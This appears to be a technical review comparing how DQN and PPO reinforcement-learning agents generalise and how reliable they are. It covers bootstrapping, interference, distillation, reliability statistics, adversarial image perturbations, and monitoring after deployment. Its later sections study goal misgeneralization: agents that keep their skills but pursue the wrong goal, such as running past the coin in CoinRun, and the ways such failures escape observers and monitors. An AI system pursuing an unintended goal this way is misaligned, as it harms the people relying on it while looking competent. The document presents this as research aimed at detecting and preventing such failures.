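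Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed how bootstrapping affects the order in which an agent learns different parts of the value function. The effect appears even with two states, A and B, that always lead to each other. Leaving A gives a reward of 1, leaving B gives 0, and γ is 0.9. The true values are 5.26 and 4.74, so the states are almost equally good. Suppose that both estimates start at 0 and that training proceeds smoothly for one unit of time:

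| Training target | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped, one step | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Full discounted return | 3.33 | 2.99 |

With bootstrapping, A temporarily looks almost three times as valuable as B. With full returns, the two estimates have the right proportion throughout.

The general result divides the error in the value estimates into components, which are the eigenvectors of the policy's transition matrix. If a component has eigenvalue μ, bootstrapped training shrinks its error in proportion to

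exp(−t(1 − γμ)),

where t is training time. Training on full returns shrinks every component in proportion to exp(−t). In the two-state example, the component shared by both states has μ = 1 and shrinks at a rate of 0.1. The difference between the states has μ = −1 and shrinks at a rate of 1.9, which is 19 times as fast.

A neural network trained this way starts with targets that change abruptly from one state to the next. Lyle and colleagues argue that this teaches the network to treat each state separately, and that it learns the broader pattern too late for that pattern to shape its features. In her doctoral thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), Lyle relates the effect to capacity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to fit new targets.

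Lyle and colleagues prove the result about the order of learning only for a table of values under a fixed policy, assuming smooth, averaged updates and a transition matrix with real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. Another theorem describes how training on some states changes the predictions for the rest in kernel methods, where a fixed measure of similarity determines how much an update at one state affects another. For neural networks, they derive an approximation which suggests that bootstrapped updates discourage interference. None of these results covers a policy that changes during training, as DQN's does, or proves that DQN will have a lower test return than PPO.

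### Measurements of interference

To measure interference in trained networks, Lyle and colleagues made one trial update for each of a set of transitions and recorded how it changed the predictions for all the others. They put the changes in a matrix and estimated its rank. The rank is highest for a lookup table, where every update affects a different entry, and falls to 1 for a network with only one weight, where every update changes all the predictions together.

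In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN's update rank rose during training and ended above an untrained network's. When the agents received no rewards, the rank stayed low. On Procgen, the researchers measured update rank for PPO and DAAC, using ten training levels per game. Early in training, DAAC's value network had the highest rank and the policies had the lowest.

These measurements don't compare DQN and PPO on the same games, and they may not isolate the effect of bootstrapping. In Raileanu and Fergus's definition of DAAC, the value network learns from the discounted rewards collected in the rest of the episode, without a bootstrapped estimate. If Lyle and colleagues kept that target, the high rank came from predicting values and not from bootstrapping.

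*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020) compared a value-based method, a version of DQN designed to curb overestimation, with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that predates PPO. Both were tested on the same task, in which an agent saw an eight-by-eight-pixel window of an image and could either move the window or guess what the image showed. Given enough training images, DQN agents with less interference tended to have larger generalisation gaps. REINFORCE agents mostly showed no strong relationship between the two.

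This supports the idea that DQN memorises when interference is low, but it is only a correlation, and the number of training images was much more closely related to the gap. The result may also not apply to PPO, because REINFORCE, unlike PPO, learns no value function.

In a separate Atari experiment, Bengio and colleagues measured how much an update for one state improved predictions for states up to 30 steps away. With Q-learning, the improvement was less than a tenth of that seen when a network learned fixed values from a fully trained agent.

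One suggested reason is that neighbouring states often need corrections in opposite directions. Suppose there are no rewards and γ is 1, so each state's target is the estimate for the next state. If the estimates along a route are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, each target is 1 higher than the current estimate, so an update that also raises neighbouring estimates improves them too. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are the same size on average but alternate in sign, so an update that corrects one estimate and moves its neighbours in the same direction makes the neighbours worse.

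Relying less on bootstrapping reduced the problem. Bengio and colleagues blended targets of different lengths using a weight λ, as PPO does, and found that neighbouring states needed more similar updates as λ approached 1. PPO often uses λ = 0.95, while plain DQN's one-step targets correspond to λ = 0. This could favour PPO, but DQN can also use longer targets, as Rainbow does. Bengio and colleagues didn't measure returns on new variants in this experiment, and they say a full explanation of the mechanism "remains elusive".

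### Distillation

Distillation trains a new network to copy one that has finished training. The new network learns from fixed targets and never fits the misleading early ones. If fitting those early targets permanently harmed the original network's ability to generalise, the new network should generalise better.

Lyle and colleagues trained copies of DQN agents on four Atari games. Some copies learned the values of all the actions, and others learned only which action the original chose. Both kinds were more consistent than the originals when the researchers added noise to the image or blended two images. The copies that learned only actions were the most robust, and they matched or nearly matched the original's score in three games. These tests altered the images but not the game itself, so they provide little evidence about generalisation to new layouts or rules.

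To study generalisation to new layouts, the researchers trained PPO agents on ten levels of each Procgen game, then copied their policies into networks of the same kind. The copies had significantly higher returns on unseen levels in bigfish, caveflyer, chaser, climber and bossfight. In these games, PPO's own training therefore produced networks that generalised less well than the same kind of network can.

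Lyle and colleagues attribute the improvement to fixed targets and the absence of bootstrapped value updates. But copying the policy also removes value prediction altogether, which should help if Raileanu and Fergus are right. A more direct test would be to distil both DQN and PPO agents on Procgen. If bootstrapping harms DQN more than PPO, the DQN copies should improve more than the PPO copies.

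### When random actions are better

The way an agent chooses its actions can also matter in an unfamiliar variant. Suppose an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to a reward of 1 in one variant, and the right door does in the other, but the agent's observations don't show which variant it is in. Each attempt takes one step, choosing the wrong door changes nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

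An agent that always tries the same door earns 1 in one variant and 0 in the other, for an average of 0.5. An agent that chooses at random each time succeeds on the first attempt with probability ½, on the second with probability ¼, and so on. Its average return is

½ + ¼ × 0.9 + ⅛ × 0.9² + … = 0.5 / (1 − 0.45) ≈ 0.91.

An agent with memory does better still. It tries one door and then the other, which earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

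Suppose DQN trains on random attempts in both variants. It computes its targets as if each retry had an independent 50% chance of success, so it learns a value of about 0.91 for each door. A tiny error then makes one value slightly higher, and the greedy agent always tries that door, earning an average of 0.5. Choosing uniformly at random 5% of the time would raise this to about 0.60.

A softmax over the two nearly equal values would choose each door about half the time and earn 0.91. PPO can learn the same behaviour directly, because it trains the policy from which it samples. DQN does worse in this example because it acts greedily, not because it learns values. Giving DQN a record of its past actions would also remove this disadvantage, but its usual stack of four frames wouldn't help, because the picture doesn't change after a failed attempt.

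This may be why PPO did much worse in miner when it acted greedily, although greedy actions helped it in fruitbot.

### New levels as hidden variants

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the same problem can arise even when the agent's observation contains all the necessary information. A map may show where the goal is, but an agent that has seen only a few maps may misread a new one. Many environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training, and it doesn't know which one it is in.

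Ghosh and colleagues describe this as an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the full state. In the epistemic version, the environment for each episode is drawn at random according to its probability given the training data, and the agent isn't told which one was drawn. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent's expected test return equals its expected return in this problem, provided the true environment comes from the assumed prior distribution. The best policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to choose some actions at random.

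"Why Generalization in RL is Difficult" (Ghosh et al., 2021) demonstrates the problem by training a DQN agent to name the type of clothing in a picture. The agent lost a point for each wrong answer and could guess up to 20 times. After training on 10,000 pictures, it either recognised a new picture immediately or repeated the same wrong answer. Two alternative agents did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

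Without memory or discounting, the best policy chooses each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. If two labels have chances of 64% and 36%, the policy should choose them about 57% and 43% of the time, which leads to an average of 0.96 wrong guesses. Always choosing the likelier label leads to an average of 7.2 with the limit of 20 guesses, and ruling out a label after it fails leads to 0.36.

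Ghosh and colleagues stress that this weakness isn't specific to DQN. Any method that treats the training levels as a fully observed problem tends towards a deterministic policy, because such a policy is enough to play those levels perfectly. PPO may therefore learn to put nearly all its probability on one action in each state, and still do so on a new level when that action is wrong.

Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere isn't a general solution. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a branching maze whose goal is at either the far left or the far right. The agent should choose a side at random and then keep going that way. In a maze with ten choices, this reaches the goal in half the attempts. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine later choices, its success rate falls to about 19%. An entropy bonus or a softmax with a fixed temperature can cause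 such mistakes, because neither depends directly on what the agent doesn't know.

The paper's own method, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between each policy and a combined one. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these to add up to 1, so it can still choose among several actions where the policies disagree. Over five runs on Procgen, LEEP had higher test returns than PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball and about the same return in bigfish. With only 50 training levels in maze, PPO ended up worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from, while LEEP did not. These results show that PPO's usual randomness isn't enough for it to generalise well, but they don't show how DQN would compare.

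The benefit of random actions also depends on the problem. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites several studies in which random policies beat deterministic ones when the agent had no memory. It also cites a 2023 study that questions how general this is, and a proof that deterministic policies that remember enough recent events can come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy with full memory. A DQN agent that remembers its recent observations and actions may therefore not need to act randomly.

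### How to tell the explanations apart

These explanations lead to different predictions about when DQN should narrow its gap with PPO. If the problem is that values depend on the length of a level, DQN should do relatively better when every level takes the same number of steps. If the problem is bootstrapping, longer targets should improve DQN's test returns even on levels of equal length, as long as exploration and replay stay the same. If the problem is greedy action choice, a trained DQN agent should do better when it samples its actions, without further training.

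The last prediction is the easiest to check, since it requires only the test proposed earlier, which runs frozen networks under several action rules. Sampling would have to beat both plain greedy play and greedy play with a few uniformly random moves. If it beat only plain greedy play, the gain might come from escaping repeated failures rather than from a better response to uncertainty.

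## Stress tests and what they say about reliability

Suppose two agents each play 100 unseen levels. Agent A gets a return of 6 on every level. Agent B gets 8 on 90 levels and 0 on the other ten, for an average of 7.2. Agent B has the higher average, but someone who can't tolerate a complete failure would choose agent A.

Average return leaves out at least four things that affect an agent's reliability: how much results vary between training runs, how low the return falls in the worst cases, how easily small input changes disrupt the agent, and whether it still pursues the intended goal in a new variant. Researchers have measured all four, but seldom with DQN and PPO in the same experiment.

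### Spread and worst cases

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use two statistics. Dispersion is the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of a set of results. Risk is the conditional value at risk,

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)],

where VaR_α(X) is the value that marks off the lowest share α of the results. With α = 0.1, this is the average of the worst tenth, which is 6 for agent A and 0 for agent B. The interquartile range is 0 for both, because all of agent B's failures lie outside the middle half. A narrow spread therefore doesn't rule out severe failures.

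Chan and colleagues apply the two statistics in three places:

| Where results vary | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within one training run | Range of the changes between evaluations | Worst drops from one evaluation to the next, and from the highest score so far |
| Between training runs | Range of the runs' scores | Average final score of the worst runs |
| Between episodes of one trained agent | Range of the returns | Average return of the worst episodes |

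Chan and colleagues compared PPO with REINFORCE and three off-policy methods (DDPG, TD3 and SAC) on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task. They compared DQN with C51, IQN (a relative of QR-DQN) and a version of Rainbow on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. DQN and PPO never appear in the same comparison. Each algorithm is ranked only against the others in its group, so a reader can't use the rankings to compare PPO with DQN, even if both placed second.

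The agent with the highest median performance wasn't always the most reliable. On the robots, SAC and TD3 had the highest medians and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. Both were relatively unreliable after training. On Atari, Rainbow had a significantly higher median than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures.

All these agents played the environment they had trained in. To assess reliability on variants, researchers would need to calculate the same statistics on unseen levels or altered games, because agents that look alike in training can differ afterwards, as the PPO agents did when they moved between CartPole engines. The number of runs also limits what the risk measure can show, since the worst tenth is three runs out of 30 but only half a run out of five.

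### Small changes to the input

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, altered the images that trained agents received in four Atari games. They tested DQN and two policy-gradient methods, A3C (an asynchronous relative of A2C) and TRPO (the direct predecessor of PPO), but not PPO itself. All three algorithms used the same network design.

In its basic form, the attack shifts every pixel by an amount ε, in the direction that does most to turn the network away from its preferred action:

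η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

Here η is the change to the image x, and J measures how far the network's output is from choosing its preferred action with certainty. A tiny ε can have a large effect because the changes add up across all the pixels. The agents' input was four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. If the output were a simple weighted sum of these numbers, an ε of 0.001 could shift it 28 times as much as changing one pixel of average weight from 0 to 1.

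DQN, TRPO and A3C were all vulnerable to attack, and changes to the input too small for a person to see often cut an agent's score by half or more. DQN was the most vulnerable, particularly in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Attacks designed against one network also worked on networks trained separately, though less well.

This result favours policy-gradient methods, but DQN may have done worse because it chooses actions greedily, so a slight shift in two close action values can change which action it picks. Letting the trained DQN agents sample actions from a softmax of their values would test this. The sample was also small. Huang and colleagues kept at most three agents per game and algorithm, chosen for their high scores, and ran each for ten episodes.

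Random noise is a milder test than noise chosen to make an agent fail. *An Atari Model Zoo* (2018) reports that agents that represent the policy directly seemed more robust to noisy images than other agents, with some caveats. This finding concerns policy-based methods as a group, so it doesn't establish how PPO compares with DQN.

In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) trained DQN, A2C and PPO on CartPole, with episodes of up to 500 steps, then trained an adversarial agent to disrupt them. At any step, the adversary could force its target to take the action with the lowest estimated value. Because Behzadan and Hsu assumed that the adversary can always mislead its target, their method measures how much damage a few wrong actions do, but not how easily a distorted input causes them.

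| Target | Return lost with up to five forced moves | Forced moves needed to destroy nearly all the return |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 462.5 | 6.95 |
| PPO | 268.2 | 7.72 |
| A2C | 224.0 | 8.71 |

When an adversary forced five moves, DQN kept the pole up for about 38 steps and PPO for about 232. When the adversary had no limit, the difference almost disappeared.

PPO's advantage in this comparison could simply reflect more training, since it trained for a million steps and DQN for 100,000. The adversary also had to learn its task, so an agent may have lost less because the adversary learned less well against it. The forced moves may also have disrupted PPO less than DQN. CartPole has only two actions, so forcing DQN to take its lowest-valued action always reversed its choice. For PPO, Behzadan and Hsu derived the action values from its value function, which isn't used to choose its actions. Where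 the value function and the policy disagreed, the adversary may have forced a move that PPO was about to make anyway.

PPO can also be very sensitive to noise. Wibowo and colleagues collect PPO's results on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, from the Robust-Gymnasium benchmark. PPO's return was 5,751 without noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered it to 901 when added to the observations and to 3,790 when added to the actions. On other control tasks, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022) found that PPO had the highest average return under heavy observation noise, but only by a small margin over SAC and two methods that train against an adversary. Neither test included DQN, which can't choose continuous actions without modification.

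### Competent play towards the wrong goal

An agent can also keep all its skills in a new variant but use them for the wrong purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with PPO in coinrun, Procgen's coin-collecting game. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. For the test, they moved the coin to a random reachable place.

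The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had trained on far more levels than PPO usually needs to close its generalisation gap on Procgen. Almost everything varied between those levels except the coin's position relative to the end, so collecting the coin and going right earned the same reward.

The standard version of coinrun also puts the coin at the end of both training and test levels, so the earlier Procgen test returns of PPO and EDE can't show whether either agent responds to the coin.

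An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed it less often than that, even with no moved coins in training, so the coin may have had some influence. When 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents missed the coin far less often, and a larger share reduced misses further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

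Other games needed more variety in training. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner, PPO learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, an agent trained with PPO to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so this is an error only if the designer intended the line to be the goal.

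An agent can also learn to pursue a useful step towards the intended goal instead of the goal itself. In a game that rewarded using keys to open chests, a PPO agent trained with twice as many chests as keys. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports that the ACE method overcame the coin problem. The agent kept learning in levels with moved coins, though without receiving rewards there, so this was not a zero-shot test.

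### What the value function learned

PPO's policy and value function learned different things in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues gave the value function 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also let the agent pass through the end wall. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right through it in all 114 cases.

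DQN chooses actions by their estimated value, so it might stop at the wall where PPO keeps running. It would then be pursuing a different wrong goal that is no better than PPO's. The experiment can't show what DQN would do, because PPO's value function predicts the returns of PPO's own policy and isn't used to rank actions.

A literature search found no study that runs the CoinRun test with DQN, although one may exist. Such a study would need DQN agents that finish most of the training levels. A weak agent would rarely reach the end without the coin, so it would seem to avoid the problem when it only lacked skill. DQN receives the same ambiguous rewards, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to be immune. In Pong, both DQN and PPO failed when the opponent's paddle stopped tracking the ball.

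### Why competence can make a failure worse

An agent that gets stuck halfway and one that runs past the coin both earn no reward, but Langosco and colleagues treat them as different failures. An incompetent agent causes harm by accident, whereas a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach situations that an incompetent one never would. For example, if a customer moves house, a delivery robot that gets lost only makes the parcel late, while one that finds its way to the old address hands the parcel to a stranger.

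The second failure is also harder to notice. The robot moves smoothly, obeys traffic rules and arrives on time, so an observer who doesn't know the new address would see nothing wrong. Its record on the old route would be excellent. Incompetence can still be worse, since a car that loses control at speed is more dangerous than one that drives carefully to the wrong place.

To tell the two failures apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One is that the agent pursues some goal R, and the other is that it follows an arbitrary fixed rule d:

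p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η gives the prior probability of each goal or rule. If the test return is low and the first number is larger on average, the agent has the wrong goal. If the second is larger, it has lost its skill.

In a test on constructed paths in a 20 by 20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading efficiently to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The calculation requires a list of possible goals with prior probabilities, and it becomes impractical in large environments. In a game like CoinRun, it's simpler to count how often the agent collects the coin, how often it reaches the end without it, and how often it dies or gets stuck.

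### Predicting and monitoring failure

Ideally, a developer would know how well an agent will do on new levels before using it there. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025) tried to predict this by training many small PPO agents, measuring each one's average return on unseen levels, and then training a separate network to estimate that return from the agent's weights alone.

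One kind of predictor treats the weights as an image, and the other uses summary statistics for each layer, such as the variance and the largest and smallest weights. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual returns.

| Environment | Weights as an image | Summary statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Minigrid, a grid with walls to cross | 0.941 | 0.885 |
| Coinrun | 0.423 | 0.568 |

The Minigrid predictions are very accurate. In coinrun, a correlation of 0.568 means the predictor accounts for about a third of the variation between agents, which is too little to certify any single agent. The coinrun agents were also trained for only 150,000 steps on 20 levels, which is 0.6% of the steps in the standard easy test.

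Moulin and colleagues predict the test return itself rather than the generalisation gap, so their predictor could do well partly by separating agents that had learned the game at all from those that hadn't. They don't report how well the training return alone would have predicted the same scores. A developer would need that comparison, because the training return takes no extra work to measure.

They also added the prediction to PPO's loss, so that training favoured weights with a high predicted score. This version earned more reward on new levels than ordinary PPO, averaged over 30 agents in each environment. They chose the strength of the new term by its effect on generalisation, which may have inflated the gain somewhat.

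The study included no DQN agents, and a predictor trained on PPO's weights probably wouldn't work on a network that outputs action values. The predictor was also trained using only ordinary levels. An agent that always runs right does well on ordinary coinrun levels, so nothing in the training data would lead the predictor to give it a low score.

Another approach is to watch the agent while it works. Wibowo and colleagues propose a simple alarm for cases where nobody knows when the environment changed. They scale performance from 0 to 1, average it over a window before and a window after each moment, and flag a possible change when

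Z_before − Z_after ≥ δ.

With δ = 0.2, a fall in the success rate from 95% to 70% would trigger the alarm. The alarm works for both DQN and PPO because it uses only their results. However, it can't identify what changed, and it goes off only after a series of failures. It also depends on how success is measured. If a CoinRun monitor counted levels finished instead of coins collected, the agent could miss most of the coins without triggering the alarm.

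Disagreement within an ensemble might give an earlier warning. EDE already calculates how much its five value heads disagree, and LEEP trains four PPO policies that could be compared in the same way. A large disagreement in an unfamiliar situation could prompt the system to stop or call a person. But disagreement would probably not reveal that an agent had learned the wrong goal. If every training level had the coin at the end, all the heads could strongly favour running right even when the coin was elsewhere.

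### What to test before relying on either

Someone choosing between DQN and PPO should list the changes the agent is likely to meet and test each one separately, because success with one change can be a poor guide to another. Wibowo and colleagues note that in a driving simulator, an agent trained with SVEA, a method designed to cope with altered images, scored roughly 90 in training and 98 in mildly different weather, but only 3.3 on new road layouts.

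At least one test should separate the intended goal from whatever usually accompanies it, as moving the coin does. If a traffic controller was trained on a junction where the longest queue was always on the main road, the test would put the longest queue on a side road. If the agent fails, adding a small share of such cases to the training data may help more than switching algorithms.

Before testing, developers should decide which failures are unacceptable. For each test, they should record the type of any failure as well as the return. They should report the average return on the worst tenth of levels alongside the overall average. They should also report the return with realistic sensor noise, measured using the same rule for choosing actions that the agent will use once deployed.

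Training ten or more agents with each algorithm shows how much the results depend on luck, but the developer will usually deploy only one agent. That agent needs its own test on fresh levels, particularly if it was the highest scorer, because its score may be partly luck. The test also has to be long, because an agent that completes 300 independent episodes without a crash could still have a true crash rate as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 episodes without a crash, and the result would still apply only to conditions like those in the test.
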